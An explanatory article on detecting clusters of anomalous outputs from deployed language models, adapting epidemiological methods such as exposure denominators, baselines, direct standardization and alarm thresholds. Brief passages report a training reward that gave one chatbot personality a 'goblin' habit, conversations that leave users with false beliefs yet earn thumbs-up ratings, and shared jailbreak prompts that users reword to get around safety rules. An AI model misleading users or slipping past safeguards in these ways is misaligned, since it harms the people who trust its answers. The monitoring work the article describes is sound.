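# Detecting clusters of anomalous outputs from deployed AI systems against usage baselines

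## What is a cluster of anomalous outputs, and why is a raw count not enough?

Cluster detection in AI means monitoring a deployed system's outputs for groups of failures larger than the amount of use can explain. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A company that runs one for millions of people will see some bad answers every day, so a single bad answer is little evidence of a fault. Its engineers want to know whether bad answers have become more frequent or more concentrated in one product, language or type of request, since either change may indicate a fixable fault. But the raw count of bad answers can also rise when nothing is broken, because more people are using the system, using it for harder tasks, or complaining more readily.

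Standard software monitoring checks only whether a response arrives quickly enough and without an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that an LLM can pass every such check while giving systematically wrong answers to one group of users, and it classes 53% of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent. To catch these failures, an operator has to judge the content of the outputs and then count the anomalous ones.

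### From a bad answer to a rate

A flagged output is one that a classifier, rule, user or reviewer has marked as a possible failure. A rule can be as simple as a search for Thai characters in a reply to an English question. A classifier is a model trained to recognize one sort of bad output. Some operators also have a second language model grade the first one's answers for quality or safety. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists this technique beside rules and classifiers, and warns that the techniques yield different kinds of evidence and cannot replace one another. Users can also flag outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which covers three faults that degraded its Claude models, mentions a "thumbs down" button in the Claude apps and a `/bug` command in the company's coding tool.

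The definition includes the word "possible" because people press the button on correct answers they dislike, and many who receive a wrong answer never notice.

A daily count of flagged outputs is hard to interpret without the exposure, or denominator, which is the number of opportunities for a failure, such as messages, conversations or active users. Flagged outputs divided by exposure give the rate. There is seldom one correct exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives the example of medical AI, where the denominator could be the number of model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informed, or patient encounters in which a model was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of model outputs, so the same harms could look hundreds of times rarer per output than per encounter.

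### Three factors in one number

Three things multiply to produce the count that an operator sees:

observed count = exposure × true failure rate × chance of being flagged

The true failure rate is the share of outputs that are bad. The chance of being flagged is the share of those bad outputs that a person or program marks. Doubling any one factor in the formula doubles the count, so it is impossible to tell from the count alone which factor changed. Santoro gives the example of reported AI harms. If they double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Better reporting and better detection both raise the chance of being flagged, and neither has anything to do with how the system behaves.

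Epidemiologists train investigators to look for the same ambiguity. *Lesson 6*, a teaching text on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists reasons why reported cases can rise while the disease does not. In resort areas and college towns, the population can jump, which changes exposure. A new physician may report cases more faithfully than the last one, or a news story may raise interest, which changes the chance that a case is flagged. AI companies' counts can also depend on how they detect problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, observes that Anthropic's published numbers of banned accounts reflect its investment in trust-and-safety tools.

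Dividing the count by exposure gives a rate that is still the product of two unknowns, how often the system fails and what share of its failures monitoring catches. A rate of 0.20% could come from a system that fails 1% of the time under monitoring that catches a fifth of the failures, or from one that fails 0.5% of the time under monitoring that catches two fifths. If the operator switches to a more sensitive classifier, the measured rate will rise even if the system fails no more often than before. For the equivalent problem in medicine, CDC advises fixing a case definition, a written set of criteria for what counts as a case, and applying it to everyone in the same way. An AI operator can do the same by running the new classifier on a sample of the previous week's outputs before comparing the two weeks.

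The formula also leaves out false flags, which can outnumber correct ones when failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a failure, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.12% of the good conversations. It will flag 800 real failures and about 1,200 good conversations, so most of the roughly 2,000 flags will be false. A small rise in how often the classifier wrongly flags good conversations would then change the total more than a sizeable change in how often the model fails.

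### Two worked cases

In this invented example, a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations on an ordinary day, and 2,000 of them are flagged. The table compares that day with two others.

| Day | Conversations | Flagged | Flagged count expected at 0.20% | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| Surge in use | 1,600,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0.20% |
| Holiday | 600,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 0.30% |

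On the day of the surge, the count rises by 60%, but so does the number of conversations, so the rate is unchanged. An engineer who watches only the count would raise a needless alarm that day and see nothing wrong on the holiday, when the count falls by a tenth. The holiday is the day to investigate, because its 600,000 conversations would produce 1,200 flagged ones at the usual rate, and there are 1,800, which is 50% more.

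The extra 600 failures are unlikely to be chance. If failures struck conversations independently, a count that averages 1,200 would typically vary by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The excess is 17 times that. Real counts vary more than independent events would, which statisticians call overdispersion, but even if the typical variation were five times as large, the excess would still be more than three times that variation. With little traffic, chance is harder to rule out. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running online services, gives the example of a system that receives 10 requests an hour, where one failed request makes an hourly error rate of 10% and may mean nothing.

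A rate therefore has to be compared with a baseline, which is the count or rate expected if nothing has gone wrong, together with its normal range of variation. Health departments usually take their baselines from the previous few weeks or from the same season in earlier years. Without an established range, a real rise can be hard to recognize. Anthropic wrote that the first user complaints about its faults, in early August 2025, were difficult to tell from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until toward the end of the month.

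A failure cluster is a larger number of flagged outputs of one kind, in one period or group, than we would expect from the usage baseline. Epidemiologists use the word "cluster" more loosely. CDC's *Lesson 6* applies it to any grouping of cases, whether or not there are more than expected, so four cancers in one neighborhood form a cluster even if a neighborhood of that size would normally have four. A failure cluster is closer to what CDC calls an outbreak, which is an excess over the expected number.

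Calculating the rates doesn't settle either case. The model could have gotten worse on the busy day despite the steady rate, if new users complained less than regular users. Holiday users may also ask for different things than weekday users, which could raise the overall rate through a mix shift (a change in the shares of different users or tasks) even if the rate within each group stays the same.

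### Time, segment and meaning

Anomalous outputs can cluster in time, in meaning, or in a segment, which is a part of the traffic defined by a known feature such as model version, language, country or server type. Many clusters are concentrated in all three ways. For example, one of Anthropic's three faults was a configuration error on one type of server that occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected two of the models on August 25–28 and a third until September 2, and only on the company's own service, not on the third-party platforms that also offer Claude.

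Segments matter because a large increase in one may barely change the overall rate. Suppose that 2% of the chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations run on one group of servers, and that the rate there jumps sixfold, from 0.20% to 1.20%. Those servers now produce 240 flagged conversations instead of 40, but the overall rate rises only from 0.20% to 0.22%, which ordinary variation might well hide. Anthropic had a similar problem again in 2026, when several changes to its coding tool each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

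Clusters of outputs that share a meaning are the hardest to look for, because someone has to think of the meaning first. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher at OpenAI who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and the one named "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of the traffic. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, and it traced this one to a reward used in training that personality. Users and employees noticed the goblins without a standing detector set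 to look for them.

### Operators and outsiders

All of this requires access to the logs. The operator, the company that runs the system, knows how many conversations took place, on which servers and with which model, and can run a classifier over them. But its access can be limited. Anthropic's privacy controls, for example, restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those nobody has reported, and the company says this hindered its search for the faults.

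Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and academics mostly see public reports. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which gathers alleged harms and near harms, and the OECD's incident monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor can split one event over several entries when news articles about it are published far apart in time, so even the incident count is uncertain. Usage figures, which are needed to turn that count into a rate, are usually missing, so researchers substitute proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles and, for deepfakes, an estimate based on the popularity of open-source tools on GitHub.

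Outsiders can get a denominator they control by sending test requests themselves. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), researchers queried 53 publicly available model services once a day for 23 days, using prompts chosen because tiny changes in a model alter the reply, and found lasting changes in 8 of them. This method can show that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether they have become worse or for whom.

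### Alarms

An alarm is a signal that a count or rate has left its expected range. In the formal version that Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives for deployed models, each completed interaction receives a score (for reliability, say, or safety), and a statistic W summarizes the scores so far. The alarm time is the first moment t at which W exceeds a threshold b:

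τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b}

The operator sets b according to how often W would cross it if nothing had changed. An alarm is a reason to investigate but does not prove a failure. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues make the same point about disease in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. In their account, a statistical deviation from the baseline can trigger an inquiry, but confirming an outbreak is a judgment that also considers severity, past experience and what could be done about it.

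Anyone setting an alarm threshold wants few false alarms, few missed failures and a short detection delay (the time between the start of a failure and the first alarm), but these goals conflict. A low threshold catches more failures and catches them earlier, but staff spend more time on false alarms. A high threshold reduces false alarms but lets real failures run longer or go undetected. Waiting for more data before deciding reduces both kinds of error but lengthens the delay. When failures are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Buehler and colleagues note that as long as terrorist attacks with disease agents are extremely unlikely, nearly every signal from a system built to detect them will be false. They also note that improving the system, with a new data source or a better algorithm, can advance one goal without harming the others. How far such improvements can go is uncertain.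 *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* reports a simulation in which no method performed well enough to be reliable in a large surveillance system.

Almost all of these methods came from other fields. Factories were the first to plot a measurement over time and act when it went outside its limits, using what engineers call a Shewhart chart. Xie's alarm rule belongs to a line of work that includes E. S. Page's "Continuous inspection schemes" of 1954. Epidemiologists adopted the same idea. *Detecting the start of an influenza outbreak* describes Serfling's proposal to track weekly influenza deaths minus the number predicted by a regression on past years, which is the holiday calculation above with a better baseline. *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* reviewed 29 studies published between 1981 and 2015 and found that methods from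 industrial quality control were still the most common.

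## How do the distortions from AI usage differ from those in disease surveillance?

Health departments can find outbreaks in routine medical records because illness shows up in those records in fairly regular ways. An AI operator who uses their methods assumes the same regularities, several of which do not hold for software.

*Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* (Lazarus, Kleinman and colleagues, 2002) describes a system in eastern Massachusetts that relied on most of the usual assumptions of disease surveillance. It counted illness among about 175,000 members of one health insurer, who got essentially all their outpatient care from the same medical practice. The population at risk was therefore a list of names, which changes little from week to week. Doctors picked diagnosis codes from a menu, and software sorted the codes into a few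 syndromes, such as lower respiratory illness. The baseline came from four years of records and accounted for the day of the week, the month, national holidays, a long-term trend and lasting differences between neighborhoods.

The system counted episodes of illness rather than visits. A return visit for the same syndrome counted as a new episode only if more than six weeks had passed since the last one. In earlier work at the same practice, this rule cut the number of respiratory events by 38%.

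Epidemiologists also know of distortions in their records and can often correct for them. Only some sick people go to a hospital, and those who do may not resemble the rest (*Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh*). Zou, Karr and colleagues (2014) found in *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* that Indiana's emergency departments reported more cases on Sundays, when urgent care centers were not available. Records also arrive late. Marsden-Haug, Foster and colleagues (2007) found in *Code-based Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness by International Classification of Diseases* that most of the US military clinics they studied took up to four days to deliver 80% of their diagnosis codes.

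### A population that can change within days

For an AI system, the counterpart of the insurer's list is all the people and programs that send it requests. That population can change within days, for instance after a launch or a news story.

WildChat-4.8M is a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that the later part of the data had huge spikes in daily conversations and in the number of internet addresses they came from. Automated requests that repeated the same wording for jobs such as translation caused the spikes, so the daily totals were a poor measure of how many people used the chatbot.

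The mix of users can also change without any spike in usage. In Hicke and Tomlinson's sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the trend came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones from the start. Among about 12,000 users whom the researchers followed individually, the changes were only about a third as large. Comparing April's failure rate with September's would therefore have largely meant comparing different people.

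### One user, many flagged outputs

Few AI monitoring systems can merge repeat events as neatly as the Massachusetts system did. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that when researchers scale weekly figures up to monthly ones, they can count a user more than once if the user has several conversations of the same worrying type, or one long conversation that runs into a second week. A user who keeps asking for a new answer can turn one problem into five flagged outputs, and a program can turn it into thousands.

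Traffic can be highly concentrated, as WildChat shows. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks. These were about 0.2% of all addresses but held about a fifth of the conversations. Templates, which they defined as openings of 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations, made up 39% of the dataset. The most common template, a set of instructions for a chatbot in a gaming group, appeared 200,698 times. These shares are no guide to the traffic of a product like ChatGPT, because a free service probably attracts more scripts than a typical product does, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat does not represent ordinary use.

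Heavy users and scripts make flagged outputs dependent, meaning that one flagged output makes another more likely. The 600 extra flagged conversations on the invented holiday were too many to be chance only if conversations failed more or less independently. One script sending the same troublesome request 600 times could have produced the whole excess. Analysts can widen the expected range to allow for dependence, and they can also count the distinct users and prompts behind the flagged outputs. Six hundred flagged outputs from 580 users are much stronger evidence of a widespread fault than 600 from one user.

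Merging repeats has a drawback that it does not have in medicine, because a retry is a new run of the model that could fail, whereas a second visit for the same cough is not a new illness. An engineer measuring how often the model fails should keep retries in both the numerator and the denominator, while someone counting how many people met the failure should merge them. The failure rate can rise while the number of affected people falls, for example if fewer users run into a fault but those who do retry more often.

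### A case whose definition changes with the software

Disease definitions aren't perfectly stable either. Marsden-Haug and colleagues narrowed a set of 29 diagnosis codes for influenza-like illness to 14 after comparing them with laboratory results. In February 2020, China's Hubei province began counting COVID-19 patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test. According to *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, this change raised the number of confirmed cases from 2,015 on February 11 to 15,151 on February 12. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* counts seven editions of China's diagnostic criteria within five months, but treats only the Hubei change as large enough to need a correction.

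Health officials announce changes to a case definition, whereas an AI operator can change one without meaning to. The obvious way is to introduce a new classifier. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model, may also change how the model words its refusals, so that a rule that looks for the old wording misses them. A new model may write longer answers, which give a classifier more text to flag. In each case, the flagged rate would change even if the quality of the answers did not.

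Estimates of rare failures are the most sensitive to such changes. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers. It warns that its estimates may change substantially as its categories and methods develop and as user behavior changes.

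A classifier's labels may also depend more on what the user writes than on how well the model performs. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model judge whether the chatbot completed each user's task, then labeled 300 of the conversations themselves. They agreed with each other on only 62%. They also found that the "incomplete" label mostly picked out conversations without a concrete task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi". If many new users typed only "Hi", the classifier would label more tasks incomplete even though the chatbot worked as well as before.

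How a company routes conversations can also distort comparisons between its models. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company had been using a router to send sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It then planned to send them to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. A model that receives the hardest conversations might have more flagged outputs for that reason alone, much as a trauma center has more deaths than a walk-in clinic.

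Frequent updates also shorten the history available for a baseline. The Massachusetts system could compare a Monday in March with the Mondays of the two previous Marches. Over the same period, a chatbot's operator may have replaced the model several times and deleted the conversations. To study a year of trends in Claude for *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period and rated ones for longer. Users who rate conversations may not be typical.

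### Who reports, and how soon

People usually see a doctor because they feel ill, but a user may enjoy a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", the risk that the AI leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not reflect their own values. They found that users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would probably miss these failures.

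Changes in who gives feedback can also create a false trend. As models get better at basic tasks, users have fewer simple errors to complain about, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common. Sharma and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for a rise in their data.

An operator that runs a classifier over all conversations, or a random sample of them, does not depend on anyone coming forward. Its logs are available almost at once, so it does not have to wait days for records as epidemiologists do. Outsiders wait far longer than epidemiologists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* puts the average delay before a report at 170 days for incidents with autonomous vehicles.

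Users can also hide a failure by adapting to it. Someone who learns that a chatbot is bad at counting may stop asking it to count, and the flagged rate falls although nobody has fixed the model. Such learning seems slow in the Copilot data. During the period Hicke and Tomlinson studied, users' messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by no more than 2%. Adaptation is therefore probably a smaller problem than the arrival of new users. But these are averages of broad measures, and a quick workaround for one fault could easily fail to show up in them.

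### What an AI operator can do that a health department cannot

An AI operator's logs include the conversations in which nothing went wrong, whereas a hospital has records of its patients but rarely an exact count of the people who could have come. The Massachusetts system was an exception because it had the insurer's list.

An operator can also replay past prompts through a new model and count the failures, whereas epidemiologists cannot expose last winter's patients to a new virus to see who gets sick. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations this way to predict how often a new model would show 20 types of undesirable behavior after its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method got the direction of change right 92% of the time. Predicting the rate itself is harder. For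 types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the replay came closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons, which is encouraging but a small sample.

Replay works less well for long conversations because the stored messages are a person's responses to what the old model wrote, and the person might have responded differently to the new model.

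Running two versions side by side avoids this problem. The operator assigns conversations at random to the old version or the new one, so any holiday, news story or change of audience affects both equally. Suppose each version handles 100,000 conversations and the usual flagged rate is 0.28%. The old version will produce about 280 flagged conversations. If the new one produces 350, the gap of 70 is nearly three times the typical chance difference of about 25, provided that the conversations are independent. However, this method will miss a fault in servers that both versions share, because the fault will raise both counts equally.

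Privacy limits these advantages. OpenAI's replay used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and those conversations may differ from everyone else's. Health researchers face similar restrictions. Zou and colleagues first received Indiana hospital records with visit dates altered to protect patients. The changes erased the weekly pattern and blurred the start of outbreaks, so the researchers had to ask for the true dates. Outside evaluators of AI systems are usually worse off because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally cannot see real users' conversations.

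### Mix shift and direct standardization

Suppose that people use a chatbot for coding and for companionship. Its classifier flags 0.1% of the coding chats and 1% of the companionship chats. If 80% of chats are about coding, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

Now a new audience arrives, and the mix becomes half and half:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%

The overall rate has nearly doubled although neither group's rate has changed. This is the mix shift in its simplest form.

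Direct standardization removes the effect by holding the mix fixed. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates between places with older and younger populations. The analyst chooses a standard set of shares, measures today's rate within each group, and combines those rates using the standard shares:

standardized rate = sum over groups of (standard share × today's rate in the group)

The table below uses the original 80/20 mix as the standard. Its last row adds a real fault that raises the companionship rate to 1.5%.

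| Day | Mix (coding/companionship) | Coding rate | Companionship rate | Overall rate | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80/20 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| New audience | 50/50 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| New audience and fault | 50/50 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.80% | 0.38% |

If only the audience changes, the standardized rate stays at 0.28%. If the fault also occurs, the rate rises to 0.38%, which is what the original audience would have experienced that day. The size of the rise depends on the standard. It is 36% with the 80/20 standard, but would be 45% with a 50/50 standard, from 0.55% to 0.80%. Analysts should therefore choose the standard in advance and keep it.

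Small groups make the standardized rate unreliable. If there were only 1,000 companionship chats in a day, about 10 would be flagged, and chance would typically move that number by about 3. Because the group still counts for 20% of the standard, a difference of three chats would shift the standardized rate by about 0.06 percentage points, a fifth of its normal value.

Sharma and colleagues tested for a mix shift in more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential had become more common, and so had the topics in which they most often occur, such as relationships and lifestyle. But the rates within those topics had also risen, so a change of topics cannot be the whole explanation. The people within each topic may have changed too. The researchers found more signs of vulnerability among users, but could not tell whether more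 vulnerable people were giving feedback or people had become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Standardization corrects only for the groups the analyst has defined, so standardizing by topic would not correct for a change in the users within each topic.

Standardization can also hide a fault that drives users away. Suppose the chatbot has 200,000 companionship chats a day, half of them long and half short, and an update raises the flagged rate in the long ones from 1% to 5% while the short ones stay at 1%. The rate for all companionship chats becomes 3%, and the standardized rate jumps from 0.28% to 0.68%. Then nine in ten people who have long chats leave. The companionship rate falls to about 1.4% and the standardized rate to 0.35%, close to normal, although the fault remains. If the analyst had also fixed the shares of long and short chats, the standardized rate would have stayed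 at 0.68%. But the analyst would have to think of length beforehand, and this works only while some long chats remain.

Standardization can also hide a real failure. If an update makes coding answers worse in a way the classifier does not detect, programmers may leave. The overall rate then rises because companionship chats, which have a higher rate, make up more of the total. Standardization removes that rise, which was the only visible sign of the failure. An operator should therefore track the number of users in each group as well as the rate. It can also replay a stored set of prompts from before the update, which includes requests from people who have since left.

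The other distortions call for different remedies:

| Confound | Disease counterpart | AI form | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | Tourists or students arrive | Traffic multiplies within days | Divide by exposure in the same period |
| Repeat events | Follow-up visits | Retries, heavy users, scripts | Count distinct users and prompts too |
| Mix shift | An aging population | New tasks or a new audience | Standardize to a fixed mix |
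| Changed definition | New diagnostic criteria | New classifier, system prompt or model | Run old and new classifiers on the same outputs |
| Selective referral | A trauma center gets the worst injuries | A router sends hard chats to certain models | Compare similar chats, or assign them at random |
| Short history | A new clinic | Frequent model updates, deleted logs | Replay stored prompts |
| Uneven reporting | Care-seeking and clinic hours | Few complaints about answers that users like | Classify a random sample of all outputs |
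| Adaptation | Patients treat themselves | Users rephrase or avoid a task | Replay the original prompts |
| Departure | Patients leave the insurer | Dissatisfied users quit | Follow a fixed group of users |

### Where the comparison with disease holds

The most obvious objection to comparing AI faults with disease outbreaks is that one user's bad answer does not cause the next user's. Zou and colleagues' model includes a contagion rate, the chance that an outbreak passes from one county to its neighbors, but most AI faults have no equivalent. A bad update can reach everyone on the affected servers at once. Operators often release updates in stages, which can look like spread on a chart, but the stages follow the operator's schedule. AI faults also have no incubation period, since they can appear in the next reply.

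But disease surveillance also covers illness that isn't contagious. Zou and colleagues designed their method for outbreaks that may or may not be contagious, and the Indiana system has helped to detect carbon monoxide poisoning. Lazarus and colleagues wanted early warning of attacks with agents such as anthrax, where many people fall ill from a single release. A faulty update resembles contaminated water. Investigators look for what the sick people have in common, such as a water main, and engineers can look for a server type or model version that the flagged outputs share. The engineers' task should be easier because there is no incubation period, so the flagged outputs begin when the fault does.

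Some AI problems begin more gradually. The rise that Sharma and colleagues found roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it built up over several months. They suggest that new models may change who uses Claude and how people behave with it, which would change the conversations. A chart of such a problem would look more like that of a slow epidemic than that of an outbreak from poisoned water.

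Copied prompts come closest to true contagion. People share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules, and the more people have one, the more can pass it on. Users may also reword a blocked prompt until it works again, much as a virus mutates. A harmless example of copying may be WildChat's second most common template, which asks the chatbot to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney and appears in 145,547 conversations. Unlike the rest of the top ten, it did not arrive in the late spikes of automated traffic. That is consistent with people sharing the prompt, although the count alone can't rule out a script. Copied prompts are less like a disease in how they are controlled, because an operator can block a prompt for everyone at once, while a health department has to vaccinate people one by one.

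The number of accounts that use a prompt each day helps tell these cases apart. If 50 accounts use it on Monday, 100 on Tuesday and 200 on Wednesday, people are probably copying it. If one account sends it 10,000 times, the source is almost certainly a script. If 10,000 accounts with different prompts all start getting bad answers on the same morning, engineers should look for a fault in the system.

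## How are counts turned into rates that can be compared from day to day?

To compare Tuesday with Monday, an operator has to choose a measure of usage (the exposure), estimate how many flagged outputs that much usage would normally produce, and judge whether the actual count differs from that estimate by more than chance would explain.

### Choosing a denominator

Most logs record four exposures: messages, conversations, active users and tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The same event can affect the rate differently depending on which exposure is used. Suppose an update doubles the length of a chatbot's replies, so users ask fewer follow-up questions. The classifier flags 2,000 replies the day before the update and 2,100 the day after. On each day, 1,500 different users receive at least one flagged reply.

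| Denominator | Exposure before | Exposure after | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (replies) | 4,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.050% | 0.070% | +40% |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 0.21% | +5% |
| Active users | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.75% | 0.75% | None |
| Tokens written | 1.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.25 per million | 0.875 per million | −30% |

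All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per message is the chance that a single reply is bad, and the rate per conversation is the share of conversations that contain a failure. The rate per user is the share of users who encounter the failure, which matters most when the failure is harmful. It also depends on the period measured, because someone who is active all week has more chances to encounter a failure than someone active for a day. The rate per token suits faults that can occur at any point in a reply, such as stray Thai characters. It would be misleading for wrongful refusals, because a reply can contain only one, however long it is.

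OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both a user rate and a message rate for some rare categories. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are not quite comparable with each other because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. These numbers describe what users wrote, not how often the model failed, but failure rates can be calculated the same way.

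The two rates together also show how concentrated a category is. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented figure), 0.01% of messages would be 0.0035 messages per user. If those messages came from 0.07% of users, each affected user would have sent an average of five.

The choice of denominator can also affect who gets the blame. Santoro argues that each denominator for medical AI implies a different theory of where responsibility lies. For example, a rate per model output draws attention to the model, whereas a rate per AI-assisted decision also draws attention to the clinician who acted on the output.

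### Setting the expected count

The simplest way to use a denominator is to multiply today's exposure by the baseline rate. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, measured how much this helps. They started from C2, an algorithm in BioSense, a US national surveillance system. C2 takes today's count of, say, respiratory visits, subtracts the mean of seven recent days and divides by the standard deviation of those days. It ignores how many patients came in total. The researchers' rate version calculates

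expected count = today's total visits × (baseline visits for the syndrome ÷ baseline total visits)

If 140 of 2,000 baseline visits were respiratory, the rate is 7%, so the expected count is 7 on a day with 100 patients and 28 on a day with 400. The rate version also replaces the standard deviation with the average gap between the actual and expected counts on each baseline day.

The researchers added artificial cases to real daily counts from 308 military facilities, mostly outpatient clinics, and 340 hospital emergency departments, then checked how often each version of the algorithm detected them. They set the thresholds so that every version raised an alarm on 1% of days, so no version could do better just by raising more alarms. They also tried a longer baseline, separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and a higher minimum for the standard deviation. The minimum matters because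 a syndrome with almost no cases has a standard deviation near zero. With a minimum of 0.2, a single case counts as five standard deviations.

The table shows the share of days on which each version detected the added cases.

| Version | Clinics, count | Clinics, rate | Emergency, count | Emergency, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day baseline, floor 0.2 | 40.6% | 43.9% | 40.2% | 39.1% |
| 7-day baseline, floor 1.0 | 52.3% | 70.8% | 50.4% | 53.6% |
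| 28-day baseline, floor 1.0 | 62.0% | 79.4% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Same, weekdays and weekends separate | 77.0% | 82.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Using total visits as the denominator helped the clinics far more than the emergency departments, probably because the clinics' traffic varied more. Each weekday brought 16–21% of a clinic's weekly visits and each weekend day only 3–4%, while emergency visits were nearly even through the week. The average error of the expected count fell from 4.2 to 2.4 in the clinics, but only from 2.2 to 2.0 in the emergency departments. In emergency departments with 8 to 20 cases of a syndrome a day, the rate version was up to one percentage point worse than the count version. Total visits also vary randomly, and dividing by them adds that variation to the comparison.

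When the researchers separated weekdays from weekends, the count version in the clinics came within five points of the rate version. Much of the denominator's benefit had therefore come from correcting for the weekly cycle. Rates should help more for an AI service whose traffic jumps after a launch, because the jump can't be predicted from the calendar, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also added cases on single days only, and it excluded syndromes that averaged 0.5 cases a day or fewer, so it provides little evidence about very rare failures.

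A failure can also increase the total used to calculate its rate. In the clinics, every extra patient with a cough added one to the total visits. The effect can be much larger with a chatbot because users resend failed requests. For example, a fault might raise the day's flagged messages from 2,000 to 3,000, while retries raise total messages from 1,000,000 to 1,200,000. The expected count would then rise from 2,000 to 2,400, and the apparent excess would shrink from 1,000 to 600. Dividing by conversations or users instead of messages avoids most of this effect.

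### Regression with an offset

A regression can do the same calculation and allow for other known influences at the same time. The usual form for counts is log-linear:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

expected count = exposure × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The term log(exposure) is the offset. The software estimates the other coefficients from past data but keeps the offset's coefficient at one, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. The other terms describe the rate. The x's can stand for the model version, the language or the product, and seasonal terms enter in the same way. Suppose b₀ is log(0.002), so the basic rate is 0.20%, and the coefficient for Spanish is 0.18, which multiplies the rate by about 1.2. The expected number of flagged conversations among 100,000 in Spanish is then about 100,000 × 0.002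 × 1.2 = 240.

An analyst can test whether the coefficient should be 1 by letting the software estimate it. An estimate of 0.9 would mean that when traffic doubles, flagged outputs rise by only 87%. The extra traffic would then differ from the usual traffic, perhaps because new users complain less or because the traffic mix has shifted, and the analyst should look for the cause.

Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023), in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, monitored sick leave in 1,376 French companies. They counted the sick-leave days booked at each company each week and used the logarithm of its scheduled working days as an offset. They also gave each company a random effect, a typical level of its own estimated partly from the other companies' data. An AI operator could use random effects in the same way for languages with little traffic.

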